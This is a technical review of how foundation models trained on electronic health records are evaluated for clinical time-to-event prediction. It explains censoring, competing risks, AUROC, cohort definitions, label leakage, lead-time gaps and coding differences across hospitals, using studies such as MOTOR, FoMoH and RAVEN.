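# Evaluating foundation models for clinical time-to-event prediction on electronic health records: what benchmarks show and where they mislead

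## Patient records, time-to-event prediction and foundation models

An electronic health record (EHR) is the dated digital record of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and visits. Hospitals and clinics write it for care and billing, and researchers reuse it to predict which patients will develop a disease, return to hospital or die. Researchers usually train a separate model for each outcome. They train a foundation model once, on many patients' records and without targeting a particular outcome, and then reuse it for many prediction tasks. In *MOTOR*, Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2024) pretrained one such model on up to 55 million patient records containing about 9 billion clinical events.

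Judging how well such a model predicts requires some terms from medical coding and survival analysis. An example with one invented patient can introduce most of them.

### One patient's record

The patient is a woman of 60. Cut down to seven lines, her record looks like this:

| Date | Event | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2016 | Clinic visit | hospital's own visit code | |
| 1 March 2016 | Haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | LOINC 4548-4 | 6.1% |
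| 24 September 2017 | Haemoglobin A1c | LOINC 4548-4 | 7.0% |
| 1 October 2017 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | ICD-10 E11.9 | |
| 1 October 2017 | Drug: simvastatin 10 mg tablet | SNOMED CT 319996000 | |
| 1 June 2018 | Clinic visit | hospital's own visit code | |
| 1 February 2020 | Clinic visit (last entry) | hospital's own visit code | |

A doctor can use medical knowledge to follow what happened in the record. Under the ranges in Mayo Clinic's test catalogue, an HbA1c of 6.1% signals a raised risk of diabetes, and 6.5% or higher indicates diabetes. Simvastatin lowers cholesterol, which matters more once a patient has diabetes. A model gets only the record's dates, codes and numbers, without these explanations.

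The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the standard list of diagnoses, and health systems use it for payment and statistics, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. SNOMED CT is a broader clinical vocabulary whose concepts link to more general ones. In an example from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Overview*, cellulitis of the foot is both a kind of cellulitis and a kind of foot disorder. LOINC covers tests and measurements. The National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* compares a LOINC code to a question and the result to its answer. In the second row of the table, 4548-4 is the question and 6.1% is the answer.

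Medical coding systems overlap and change over time. Type 2 diabetes is E11.9 in ICD-10 but 44054006 in SNOMED CT. ICD-9 took effect in 1979, ICD-10 in 1993 and ICD-11 in 2022, so a long record can mix revisions. For *FoMoH*, a comparison of six foundation models on Columbia University records from 1986 to 2023, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) first had to convert the ICD-9 codes to ICD-10.

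Two common formats make records from different hospitals easier to process. OMOP, the data model of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, is a database layout with standard vocabularies into which a hospital translates its own entries. The Medical Event Data Standard, or MEDS, is simpler. It has four columns, for the patient, the time, the code and an optional number, much like the table above. MEDS is easy to adopt because its codes need not follow a shared vocabulary, but this also means that two hospitals can both have valid MEDS files with no diabetes codes in common. Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research* (2026) reports that 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted MEDS.

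### From "whether" to "when"

Suppose that on 1 June 2018 the woman's doctor wants to know her risk of a heart attack. That date is the prediction time, and the model may use only what came before it. The simplest task is a yes/no question with a fixed horizon, such as whether she will have a heart attack within two years.

Suppose a patient's record stops 20 months into a two-year prediction window, with no heart attack so far. Nobody knows whether she had one in the last four months. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ends before the event, so only a lower bound on its time is known. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists the usual causes: the study closes, the patient is lost to follow-up, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. In hospital records, researchers often have to guess whether a patient was lost to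 follow-up, because patients seldom say they are leaving and their entries just stop.

For the yes/no task, an evaluator can drop a patient who leaves early or count her as a "no", but both choices distort the result. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have a heart attack in the first year, 40 others leave the health system at the end of that year, and 5 of the remaining 55 have a heart attack in the second year. Dropping the 40 who left gives a two-year risk of 10 in 60, or 16.7%, while counting them as "no" gives 10 in 100, or 10%. The standard survival method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, includes each patient for as long as she was under observation. The chance of avoiding a heart attack is 95/100 in the first year and, for those who do, 50/55 in the second. Multiplying these gives an 86.4% chance of avoiding a heart attack for two years, or a risk of 13.6%.

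A time-to-event task keeps the woman in the data as a pair: 20 months, event not observed. *DeepSurv*, a 2018 survival model built on a neural network, uses the same notation as most of the field, a time T and an indicator E, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if the patient was censored. The aim is then to estimate the whole distribution of the time until the event, usually through the survival function, the probability that the event has not yet happened at time t:

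S(t) = Pr(T > t)

"Survival" here means only that the event, in this case a heart attack, has not happened. The two-year risk is 1 − S(2 years), and the same curve gives the risk at one year or five. A yes/no label at two years discards the timing. Heart attacks in month 1 and month 23 both count as "yes", while one in month 25 counts as "no", the same as never having one.

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not had it yet:

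λ(t) = lim (δ → 0) Pr(t ≤ T < t + δ | T ≥ t) / δ

Either function determines the other, since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du). If the woman's hazard were a constant 0.03 per year, her chance of avoiding a heart attack would be exp(−0.06), or 94%, over two years and exp(−0.15), or 86%, over five. Because the hazard can change from one period to the next, many models estimate it first and then derive the survival curve from it.

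All of this assumes that censoring is uninformative, meaning that the 40 patients who left were as likely to have a heart attack afterwards as the 55 who stayed. Steinberg and colleagues treat this assumption as standard, as does most of the field. It seems doubtful for hospital records, because people who move to a nursing home and people who feel too well to bother with check-ups both disappear from the data for reasons closely tied to their health.

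Death is a competing event, meaning that it makes the outcome of interest impossible. Analysts often treat it as ordinary censoring, as if the dead patient might still have a heart attack later, and this inflates estimated risks. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular death in patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The estimate was 43.0% when deaths from other causes were censored, but 36.8% with the cumulative incidence function, which counts an event only if it comes before any competing one.

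The error can be much larger in the patients doctors worry about most. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, tested a widely recommended kidney-failure equation on Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. In the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the average predicted five-year risk was 81%, but 58% developed kidney failure. The competing risk of death explained the overestimate. Foundation models can make the same error. Steinberg and colleagues censor each record at death "for simplicity", so a MOTOR curve for a frail 85-year-old shows her risk of an event as if she could not die of something else first.

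### Pretraining on records

Labelled examples are scarce for most diseases, and censoring makes them scarcer. Pretraining gets around this by teaching the model to predict some parts of a patient's history from other parts, which requires no labelling. There are three main ways to do this.

Masked modelling hides some events in a record and trains the model to predict them from the events before and after them. In the woman's record, it might hide the simvastatin prescription, and the model would have to predict it from the diabetes diagnosis beside it and the earlier and later visits.

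In next-event prediction, the model uses only the earlier events in a record to predict the next one, as a chatbot's language model does with words. Given everything up to the 7.0% blood sugar result, it must predict the diabetes diagnosis that follows. This trains the model on the order of events but not the time between them, unless the designers add that information, for instance by inserting special tokens for elapsed days. (A token is one item in the sequence that the model processes.) *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which the model predicts all the events of the next visit.

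Time-to-event pretraining applies survival analysis to thousands of codes at once. From each point in the record, the model predicts the time until each code next appears. MOTOR does this for 8,192 codes. For a prediction made on 1 October 2017, the correct answer for a clinic visit is eight months. For a heart attack it is "more than 28 months", because the record ends before one occurs. Training still uses this censored answer, and its targets include rare diseases many years away as well as blood tests due the next week.

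In principle, the third objective suits time-to-event tasks best, and the available results tend to support this. Steinberg and colleagues found that it beat next-event pretraining by an average of 2.0%. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) extended it to predict a test's result together with its timing, and reported better average performance than earlier objectives across 15 tasks at two institutions. In both studies, however, the objective that performed best was the one the team had developed.

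Comparisons between published models also don't isolate the effect of the training objective. Pang and colleagues compared two masked models, three next-event models and MOTOR, all at around 120 million parameters, but the models also differed in their inputs. CORE-BEHRT, one of the masked models, received no laboratory tests or procedures, while MOTOR received every type of data, so a performance gap between them could come from the objective or from the missing inputs. Cleaner evidence comes from experiments like those of Jing and colleagues, who also changed the objective while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

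### Three ways to use a pretrained model

A pretrained model converts a patient's history up to the prediction time into a list of numbers, often called an embedding or representation. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, every model's list had 768 entries. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and fits a simple regression from those numbers to the outcome, using patients whose outcome is known. It takes little compute and is a fairly direct test of what pretraining has put into the representation.

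Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained model but adjusts all of its weights for the new task. It can be more accurate, but it takes more computing time. It also makes the comparison somewhat less clear, because a good score may come as much from the extra training as from the pretraining. Steinberg and colleagues report both versions of MOTOR, along with a third that they trained from scratch on each task, which is needed to see what pretraining contributed.

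Zero-shot prediction uses no labelled examples. A model trained to generate future events can simulate many possible continuations of the woman's record, and if 7 of 100 contain a heart attack, her estimated risk is 7%. Rajamohan and colleagues tested zero-shot prediction on new cases of dementia and knee osteoarthritis within two and five years, and found that it performed comparably to a fully fine-tuned masked model. The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading, because the model can only generate codes that were in its pretraining data. It has therefore had plenty of dementia cases to learn from, though not as a labelled task.

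### AUROC

The score that most studies report is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning: the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Take five other patients, all followed for the full two years:

| Patient | Predicted two-year risk | Heart attack within two years |
|---|---|---|
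| A | 30% | yes |
| B | 20% | no |
| C | 12% | yes |
| D | 8% | no |
| E | 5% | no |

Two patients, A and C, had a heart attack and three, B, D and E, did not, which makes six pairs with one patient from each group. A ranks above B, D and E. C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

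The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing all five by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though patient A's predicted risk would fall to 3%. Calibration is a separate property that describes how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. The AUROC is also the same whether A's heart attack came in the first month or the last, whereas the C-index, a related measure, compares pairs of patients by who had the event sooner. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, studies of rare diseases often add the AUPRC, which reflects how many of the flagged patients are real cases.

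### From raw record to published score

A figure like 0.83 is the result of many steps, and a mistake or a debatable choice at any of them can change it.

1. Staff record the care they give. A heart attack treated at another hospital may leave no trace.
2. Data engineers standardise codes and units. At Columbia, 14.3% of laboratory tests had no numerical result, and Pang and colleagues kept those tests with the value marked as missing.
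3. They convert the data to a common format and divide the patients into training, tuning and test groups. If a test patient's record slips into pretraining, the score is too good.
4. Researchers choose an objective and pretrain the model, or take over a model that another institution trained on its own codes.
5. They define the task: who is still at risk, when the prediction happens, how far ahead it reaches and which entries count as the disease. Rajamohan and colleagues warn that scores rise misleadingly when repeat entries of an old diagnosis pass for new cases.
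6. They fit a probe, fine-tune the model or use it zero-shot, and do the same work, ideally with equal care, for the simpler models it has to beat.
7. They turn the output into a risk or a survival curve, and decide what to do about patients who left or died.
8. They compute a score, often average it over several tasks, and publish it, in many cases from the same health system that supplied the training data.

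## Turning patient histories into prediction tasks

Researchers have to define the prediction task themselves when they use health records, and their choices can change a model's AUROC by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Building one task

Take the invented woman of 60 again, and suppose the task is to predict a stroke.

The first step is to choose the prediction time, which many teams tie to an event in the record. Pang and colleagues predict readmission at discharge, and they make their prediction of in-hospital death 48 hours after admission. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) instead predicted at several points along each patient's record. Their two-year heart-failure test has 263,220 prediction windows from 81,259 patients. Only 1.09% of the windows are positive,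 but 2.45% of the patients have at least one positive window, so the outcome looks rarer when counted by window than by patient.

Researchers next define the at-risk cohort, the patients who could still have the outcome for the first time. At a minimum, they remove everyone who already has the disease. Pang and colleagues also require a risk factor or an early symptom. Their list for stroke includes high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes, so the woman joins the cohort on 1 October 2017, when her doctor records type 2 diabetes. Some of their written rules overlap with the outcome. The codes that admit patients to the hypertension cohort include I10 to I1A, the ICD-10 codes for hypertensive disease, so a single diagnosis record could seemingly both admit a patient and count as the outcome.

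A patient's record can be used only if it covers the required history. Pang and colleagues require two years of observation, which the woman reaches in March 2018. Gao and colleagues give the model only the last 365 days. On 1 June 2018, that input would contain her blood sugar of 7.0% and her diabetes diagnosis, but not the 6.1% from 2016.

A longer horizon requires longer follow-up, which quickly shrinks the data. In the ten years of NYU Langone records that Gao and colleagues used, extending the horizon from two years to five cuts the number of heart-failure windows from 263,220 to 52,072. Researchers must also decide how to handle patients whose records end early. For readmission, Pang and colleagues drop anyone whose observation ends within the 30-day window. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts new diagnoses after a hospital stay and counts a patient with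 no later admission as a "no", even though the patient may have moved away or died.

Pang and colleagues ignore readmissions on the day of discharge. They also require 180 days between two heart-attack diagnoses so that follow-up codes for one heart attack aren't counted as a second one.

The last step is to split the data by patient. The heart-failure test above has more than three windows per patient, and windows from the same patient share much of their history and often their outcome. If one window were in the training set and another in the test set, a model could score well by recognising the patient. With a foundation model, the split has to come before pretraining, because a model pretrained on a test patient's later records has already been trained on that patient's outcome.

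The three studies made quite different choices:

| Choice | Pang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction time | A visit after the patient joins the at-risk cohort | Several points per record | Hospital discharge |
| At risk | Risk factor or symptom | No earlier diagnosis | No earlier diagnosis |
| History | At least two years | Last 365 days | All earlier admissions, if any |
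| Horizon | One year for most diseases | Two and five years | 30, 90 and 365 days |
| Period skipped after the prediction time | None, except 90 days for schizophrenia | One year | None, or seven days in a second analysis |

### Definitions that travel: ACES and MEDS

Papers often describe these choices in a paragraph of prose, and readers can't always rebuild the cohort from it. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to reconstruct the cohorts of published studies on MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive-care records. The attempt failed to reproduce more than half of the cohorts reliably, and cohort sizes differed by up to 25%.

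ACES, the Automatic Cohort Extraction System, replaces the paragraph with a configuration file that a computer can run. Part of the file holds "predicates", which link a concept such as "admission" to the codes of one particular dataset. The rest holds "windows", which define stretches of time relative to those events and mention no codes at all. An example from Xu and colleagues predicts death in hospital:

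| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Predicates | This dataset's codes for admission, discharge and death |
| Trigger | Every admission |
| Input | Everything up to 24 hours after admission, with at least five events |
| Gap | The first 48 hours after admission, with no discharge or death in them |
| Target | From the end of the gap to discharge or death, whichever comes first |

ACES returns a table with a patient, a prediction time and a label in each row. Another hospital can run the same task by changing the codes in the predicates and keeping the windows as they are. MEDS has fixed columns, so ACES can find the data it needs, but it has no shared vocabulary, so the predicates have to specify each hospital's codes. Hospitals can then compare models on the same task without sharing any patient data. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) describes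 MEDS-DEV, a benchmark based on this principle, and Pang and colleagues released their 14 tasks in a form that works with ACES.

A task definition written for one dataset can yield very few patients in another. Xu and colleagues ran nine tasks on 47,954 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The task on heart attacks one to five years after admission yielded 3,329 patients, while a task on weakened pumping of the heart within nine months of an electrocardiogram yielded 14.

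A shared file can still be wrong, but other researchers can check it. In the same run, the task on death within 30 days of discharge produced 68,547 samples, while the task on readmission within 30 days of discharge produced 464,821 from fewer patients. Both should start from discharges, so at least one of the files probably counts something else. The hardest disagreements, over which codes define a heart attack, remain in the predicates.

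### Repeated diagnoses

Once a doctor has recorded diabetes, the code tends to recur at later visits, so predicting which codes will appear next is much easier than predicting who will become ill.

Suppose 1,000 patients are about to make a visit. Of these, 100 already have diabetes, and the diabetes code is recorded again at the visit for 80 of them. Of the other 900, 9 are diagnosed for the first time. A rule that repeats old diagnoses finds 80 of the 89 diabetes codes, and 80% of its predictions are correct. Its AUROC is 0.94, but it finds none of the 9 new cases. Among the 900 patients for whom a warning might have been useful, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

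Rajamohan and colleagues warned of this in 2025, and Gao and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, followed up with a larger model called RAVEN. Its data cover 1.29 million NYU Langone patients from 2013 to 2023, 70% of them for training. Like the 2025 model, RAVEN predicts a patient's whole next visit. To discourage mere repetition, the training procedure gives each event that does occur at that visit a weight

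w = max(λᶜ, w_min)

where c is the number of times the code already appears in the patient's record. With λ = 0.5, a first diabetes diagnosis has a weight of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, down to a small minimum. With λ = 1, all events count equally.

The team also introduced the on-time ratio, which measures how many of the patients who eventually develop a disease were flagged by the model no later than their first recorded diagnosis. Gao and colleagues define the denominator in two ways. In the results section, it is the patients whom the model flagged at any time; in the methods formula, it is everyone who developed the disease after the first visit. If 100 patients develop a disease, and the model flags 60 of them at some point but only 30 in time, the ratio is 50% by the first definition and 30% by the second. Neither version penalises false alarms, so a model that flagged everybody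 immediately would score 100% on both.

Stronger down-weighting improved the timing. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 nearly doubled the on-time ratio for heart attacks, and Gao and colleagues found similar gains for heart failure, knee osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The AUPRC over all events, new and repeated, tended to fall. This drop may not reflect a real trade-off, because some of the lost AUPRC was credit for repeating old diagnoses, and a score that mixes new and old events can't show how much.

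The down-weighting matters much less in a test restricted to first diagnoses, which shows its effect more clearly. Averaged over seven diseases, the AUROC at two years was 0.780 with λ = 0.5 and 0.772 without down-weighting. At five years, the averages were 0.752 and 0.751, respectively. The largest gain at two years was 0.020, for knee osteoarthritis. For pancreatic cancer at five years, λ = 0.25 lowered the AUROC by 0.046, though only 39 patients in that test developed the disease. Removing patients who already have the disease from the test is therefore the essential fix, because it prevents the inflated score however the model was trained. Changing the training adds a modest improvement for some diseases.

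### Patients who could never be cases

Removing existing cases still leaves people who can't develop the disease at all. Consider a prostate cancer test on the whole population, in which women make up half of the controls (the patients without the outcome). Suppose the model ranks every woman below every man, and that its AUROC among men is 0.70. A random case is always a man. He outranks all of the female controls and 70% of the male ones, so the overall AUROC is

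0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85

Including women as controls in a prostate cancer task can raise a model's AUROC without making it any better at predicting which men will develop the disease. If women made up 90% of the controls, a model that ranked every woman below every man but guessed at random among men would reach an AUROC of 0.95.

Age has a similar effect, because young men seldom get prostate cancer. RAVEN's AUROC for prostate cancer at two years was 0.910 in the full test population. Gao and colleagues also report the results for men by age, next to two simple models that use age, sex, race and ethnicity, and counts of past codes and visits:

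| Men aged | Positive windows | RAVEN | Better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13 | 0.893 | 0.862 |
| 40–60 | 416 | 0.651 | 0.614 |
| 60–70 | 293 | 0.592 | 0.542 |
| 70–80 | 147 | 0.542 | 0.570 |

The AUROC in the top row is based on 13 positive windows, and that age group still mixes very young men with men in their late thirties. Nearly all cases are in men aged 40 or older, and the AUROC in those age groups never exceeds 0.65. The model would give little help to a doctor choosing which 65-year-old men to test for prostate cancer, although the figure of 0.910 is correct for the population as a whole.

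RAVEN retains more of its performance on other diseases. Gao and colleagues repeated their tests on only men for prostate cancer, people aged 65 and over for dementia, 45 and over for heart failure and knee osteoarthritis, and 40 and over for COPD and heart attack. RAVEN outperformed both simple models in all 12 comparisons. For heart failure at two years, its AUROC fell from 0.857 in the full population to 0.810 in the restricted one, where the better simple model reached 0.739. RAVEN also performed best in all 16 combinations of age band, sex and horizon for heart failure, and in 73 of 88 across the six diseases. The exceptions include heart attacks within five years among men aged 70 to 80, where RAVEN scored 0.525 and a simple model scored 0.597.

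So RAVEN gets information about heart failure from the records beyond age, sex and how often people see a doctor. The comparison doesn't show that this requires a foundation model, because the simple models received no individual diagnoses, drugs or test results. A regression given those would be a stronger baseline.

### Events already under investigation

Suppose a man sees his doctor on Monday about weight loss and yellowing skin. The doctor orders a scan, and on Friday the man is diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. A model that predicts the cancer on Monday evening is right, but its input includes the scan order, and the doctor already suspects cancer.

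This is a mild form of leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the model's input in a way that would not help in real use. More blatant leakage comes from misleading dates. In MIMIC, as Chen and colleagues point out, hospital diagnosis codes describe a whole stay, and staff assign them at discharge for billing. An evaluator who dated those codes to the day of admission would give the model information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

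The usual protection against diagnoses already under way is a lead-time gap, a period after the prediction time in which outcomes don't count. Gao and colleagues use a full year and remove every window in which the disease first appears during that year. Their "two-year" task is therefore about the second year only, among people who got through the first without the diagnosis. In terms of the survival function, the target changes from 1 − S(2), the ordinary two-year risk, to

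1 − S(2)/S(1)

With a constant hazard of 0.03 per year, the ordinary two-year risk is 5.8%, but the risk in this task is 3.0%. Someone who read 3.0% as the two-year risk would underestimate it by almost half.

Chen and colleagues show how a much shorter gap can affect a comparison. Their system, BAR, predicts eight conditions after a hospital stay that included intensive care. It uses a language model to search a medical knowledge graph (a database of links between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts) and combines the results with the patient's diagnoses. Without a gap, BAR's average AUPRC was 19.5% on MIMIC-III and 18.7% on MIMIC-IV, about three percentage points higher than the best competitor on each.

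The team then removed every hospital stay that a first diagnosis of the target disease followed within seven days, and retrained all of the models. This took out less than 1% of the stays but a large share of the early positives:

| Horizon | Positives removed (MIMIC-III / MIMIC-IV) | BAR's remaining AUPRC lead, in points (MIMIC-III / MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% / 25% | +0.36 / −0.31 |
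| 90 days | 15% / 13% | +2.95 / +2.66 |
| 365 days | 10% / 7% | +3.43 / +3.65 |

With the seven-day gap, BAR loses its lead at 30 days. This is fairly weak evidence that the lead came from diagnoses doctors were already pursuing. A seven-day gap would remove 23% of the positives in a 30-day window even if diagnoses were spread evenly, and the actual shares are only slightly higher. The excess comes largely from conditions that can arise quickly. On MIMIC-III, the first week held 36% of the 30-day positives for high blood potassium but 18% of those for chronic kidney disease. BAR's advantage was also weakest at 30 days before the team introduced the gap.

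The gap also fails to exclude some conditions that doctors had missed, because Chen and colleagues date each new diagnosis to the end of the later hospital stay. If a patient returns on day 2 with a missed condition and goes home on day 10, the diagnosis is dated to day 10 and the patient stays in the test.

### What exclusions cost

Each of these repairs changes the question or the population, and some do more damage than others.

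Rules that select patients by sex, age, earlier diagnoses or length of history use facts that a doctor has on the day, so a hospital can apply the same rules before it runs the model. But the score doesn't measure how well the model works for the patients these rules exclude, who can be a large group. Chen and colleagues started with 43,966 MIMIC-III stays and excluded 29% of them from the heart-failure task because the patient already had heart failure. Requiring two years of history excludes people who are new to a health system, and probably many who rarely seek care.

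Rules that exclude patients based on what happens later are harder to defend, because nobody can apply them at the prediction time. In the ACES example, the model's input ends 24 hours after admission, but the test leaves out everyone who dies or goes home in the following day. A hospital running the model at 24 hours would still have those patients on its wards, including some of the sickest. Similarly, a clinic using RAVEN could not exclude patients who will be diagnosed within a year.

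The schizophrenia task of Pang and colleagues goes furthest in this direction, since its prediction time depends on the outcome. All of the patients have had another psychotic disorder. The prediction time is 90 days before diagnosis for the 636 who later received a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and 90 days before the end of the record for the 2,634 who did not. The 90-day gap excludes the final clues before diagnosis, but a clinic could not choose this prediction time because it would not know the diagnosis date in advance. The two groups may also differ for reasons unrelated to illness, because the controls' prediction times all fall shortly before their records end. If their visits become less frequent by then, a model could use that decline to identify controls and appear to predict schizophrenia.

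A gap is still useful when the goal is to warn doctors before they would otherwise notice a disease. The right length depends on the disease. A week may cover the work-up for a blood clot, while dementia can take years to appear in the record. It therefore helps to report scores with and without the gap, along with the number of cases removed, as Chen and colleagues did. RAVEN's two-year and five-year scores at NYU Langone all use the one-year gap, so they don't show how well RAVEN predicts diagnoses within the first year.

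## How differences in medical coding change inputs and outcomes

Removing patients who already have a disease works only if the codes show who has it and since when. Coding varies between countries, hospitals and decades. This variation can distort a model's input records, which makes its predictions worse. It can also distort the outcomes that a benchmark uses to score those predictions, so the measured performance can be too high or too low.

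### Why one illness leaves different codes

The invented woman's diabetes is coded as E11.9 because her doctor diagnosed it in 2017. Three years earlier, the same diagnosis would have been coded as 250.00, because American hospitals used ICD-9 until October 2015.

Payment rules also affect which diagnoses are recorded. A bill lists the diagnoses that justify that day's care, so long-standing diabetes may be missing from the bill for a broken wrist. A diabetes code may also appear on the bill for a blood test that then rules diabetes out. Many hospitals also keep a problem list, a summary of a patient's conditions that doctors update by hand, and an entry can stay there for years after the problem has gone. As Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) explain in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, the updated report on the FoMoH benchmark,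 Columbia's diagnosis data combine bills with problem lists. A diabetes code in these data can therefore mean that a doctor treated diabetes that day or only that someone added it to the problem list.

Hospitals also have their own names for tests, drugs and procedures. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) counted 105,551 concepts in the terminology used at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), but 15,516 after translation into OMOP's standard vocabularies. When they wrote out the events in words under both systems, only two descriptions appeared in both sets.

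Sites also differ in how much they record. Jeanselme and colleagues report an average of 118.4 distinct events per patient per year in Columbia's data and 28.6 in Stanford's.

### Mapping a diagnosis and a blood test

Suppose the woman's doctor had diagnosed her diabetes in 2014 and entered 250.00. The FoMoH team would have converted it in up to four steps:

1. They look up the code in the General Equivalence Mappings, the official US conversion tables. For 250.00, the tables give E11.9.
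2. If the tables offer several ICD-10 codes, they take the most frequent one.
3. If that code doesn't occur in Columbia's data, they use its parent, a more general code.
4. If the tables don't contain the ICD-9 code at all, they drop the diagnosis.

Each step can lose information. The ICD-9 code 250.00 covers diabetes of "type II or unspecified type", so the conversion gives some patients a more definite diagnosis than their doctors made. If an old code corresponds to three new ones that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of later diagnoses, the second step assigns the most common one to every older patient and is probably wrong for about 40% of them. Dropping a code does the most damage, because the patient appears never to have had the disease and a later ICD-10 entry looks like a first diagnosis.

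Leaving codes unconverted also has a drawback. Jeanselme and colleagues kept MIMIC-IV's original mixture of ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. Unless a model has some other link between the two systems, it receives a diabetes code from 2012 and one from 2017 as unrelated symbols and has to learn from context that they mean nearly the same thing.

Laboratory values also need converting. The woman's HbA1c of 7.0% would be recorded as 53 mmol/mol in much of Europe, usually under a different LOINC code. For a model trained on percentages, 53 would be an impossibly high value. The Columbia team converted each test's results to the most common unit for that test where possible. They marked values as missing for the 5.3% of laboratory tests without a unit and the 14.3% without a number. An HbA1c of 7.0 without a unit would thus become "HbA1c, value unknown", which still indicates that a doctor had a reason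 to order the test. The team also dropped the 6.23% of numerical values that had no associated code.

Steinberg and colleagues released the weights of MOTOR, the time-to-event model, so other hospitals could in principle run it without any pretraining. Jeanselme and colleagues wanted to test these weights at Columbia but could not, because they had too little information about the laboratory units in MOTOR's original training data. They pretrained their own copy instead, so their MOTOR results, including its first place for discrimination, don't show how well the released model would work at another hospital.

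### Codes outside the vocabulary

Most foundation models have a fixed vocabulary of the codes they learned during pretraining. When a record contains a code outside that vocabulary, the usual solution is to translate it or leave it out.

CLMBR-T-Base, a next-event model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford records, has a vocabulary of 26,249 codes. When Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026, *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*) tried to apply it to the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, they could match only 7,969 of the cohort's 50,702 codes. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026, *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*) applied the same model to data from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. When a code had no match, they searched for an equivalent or a more general parent, up to three levels away. The Toronto group applied a model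 pretrained at SickKids to MIMIC and dropped anything outside the model's vocabulary.

| Pretraining data | New data | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | UK Biobank, all codes | 16% of codes, 25% of events |
| Stanford | Pavia, diagnoses | 98.23% |
| Stanford | Pavia, procedures | 74.75% |
| Stanford | Pavia, laboratory tests | 68.79% |
| Stanford | Pavia, drugs | 35.61% |
| SickKids | MIMIC, all events | 31% of events |

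The 98.23% figure counts a diagnosis as matched even if the model receives only a broader category. Filtering and mapping reduced a database with hundreds of thousands of concepts to 4,017 distinct tokens. Nearly two thirds of the drug codes were lost, which matters for any disease that is recorded mainly through its treatment.

The comparison in Pavia also can't show how much the mapping reduced performance. Nicora and colleagues tested the foundation model against simpler models that count codes, but the counts for earlier admissions included only codes that were successfully mapped. A local model using all of the hospital's codes would have been a stronger baseline.

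The low figure for MIMIC is more surprising, because both hospitals' data were already in OMOP format. But a children's hospital and an adult hospital can record different things in the same format. The SickKids model also joined codes to their attributes, so even a test used at both hospitals could produce a token the model hadn't been trained on.

One way to handle coding differences is to limit the vocabulary to items that every hospital can supply. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes converting two hospitals' records to the Common Longitudinal ICU Format, which maps local laboratory and vital-sign codes to a minimum set of intensive-care measurements. The resulting vocabulary has 1,385 tokens. This seems practical for intensive care, where hospitals measure many of the same things, but such a short list would omit much of what predicts a rare disease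 years ahead.

### Turning events into tokens

Even with perfect codes, researchers have to decide how to present them to the model. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three such decisions on SickKids data. They pretrained eight models, one for each combination of the options below, and fitted linear probes for 74 hospital tasks.

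| Better option | Alternative | AUROC gain | Tasks improved | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and value in one token | Separate tokens for code and value | 0.008 | 73 of 74 | 39.5% less |
| Time given by the patient's age in days | Extra tokens for elapsed time | 0.007 | 71 of 74 | 9.6% less |
| Order, collection and result as separate events | Result only | 0.007 | 64 of 74 | 35.6% more |

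In the first comparison, the woman's blood sugar result could be one token ("HbA1c, top tenth") or two ("HbA1c" and "top tenth"). Using two tokens keeps the vocabulary small, but "top tenth" then means high blood sugar after one code and failing kidneys after another, and the model must learn each combination from limited data.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When Guo and colleagues removed all values, leaving only codes, the two methods performed about equally. Adding the values back raised the AUROC by 0.009 with joint tokens and hardly at all with separate ones. The gap was unchanged when both versions received the same number of events, a check made because separate tokens lengthen records and could have caused the model to lose older history.

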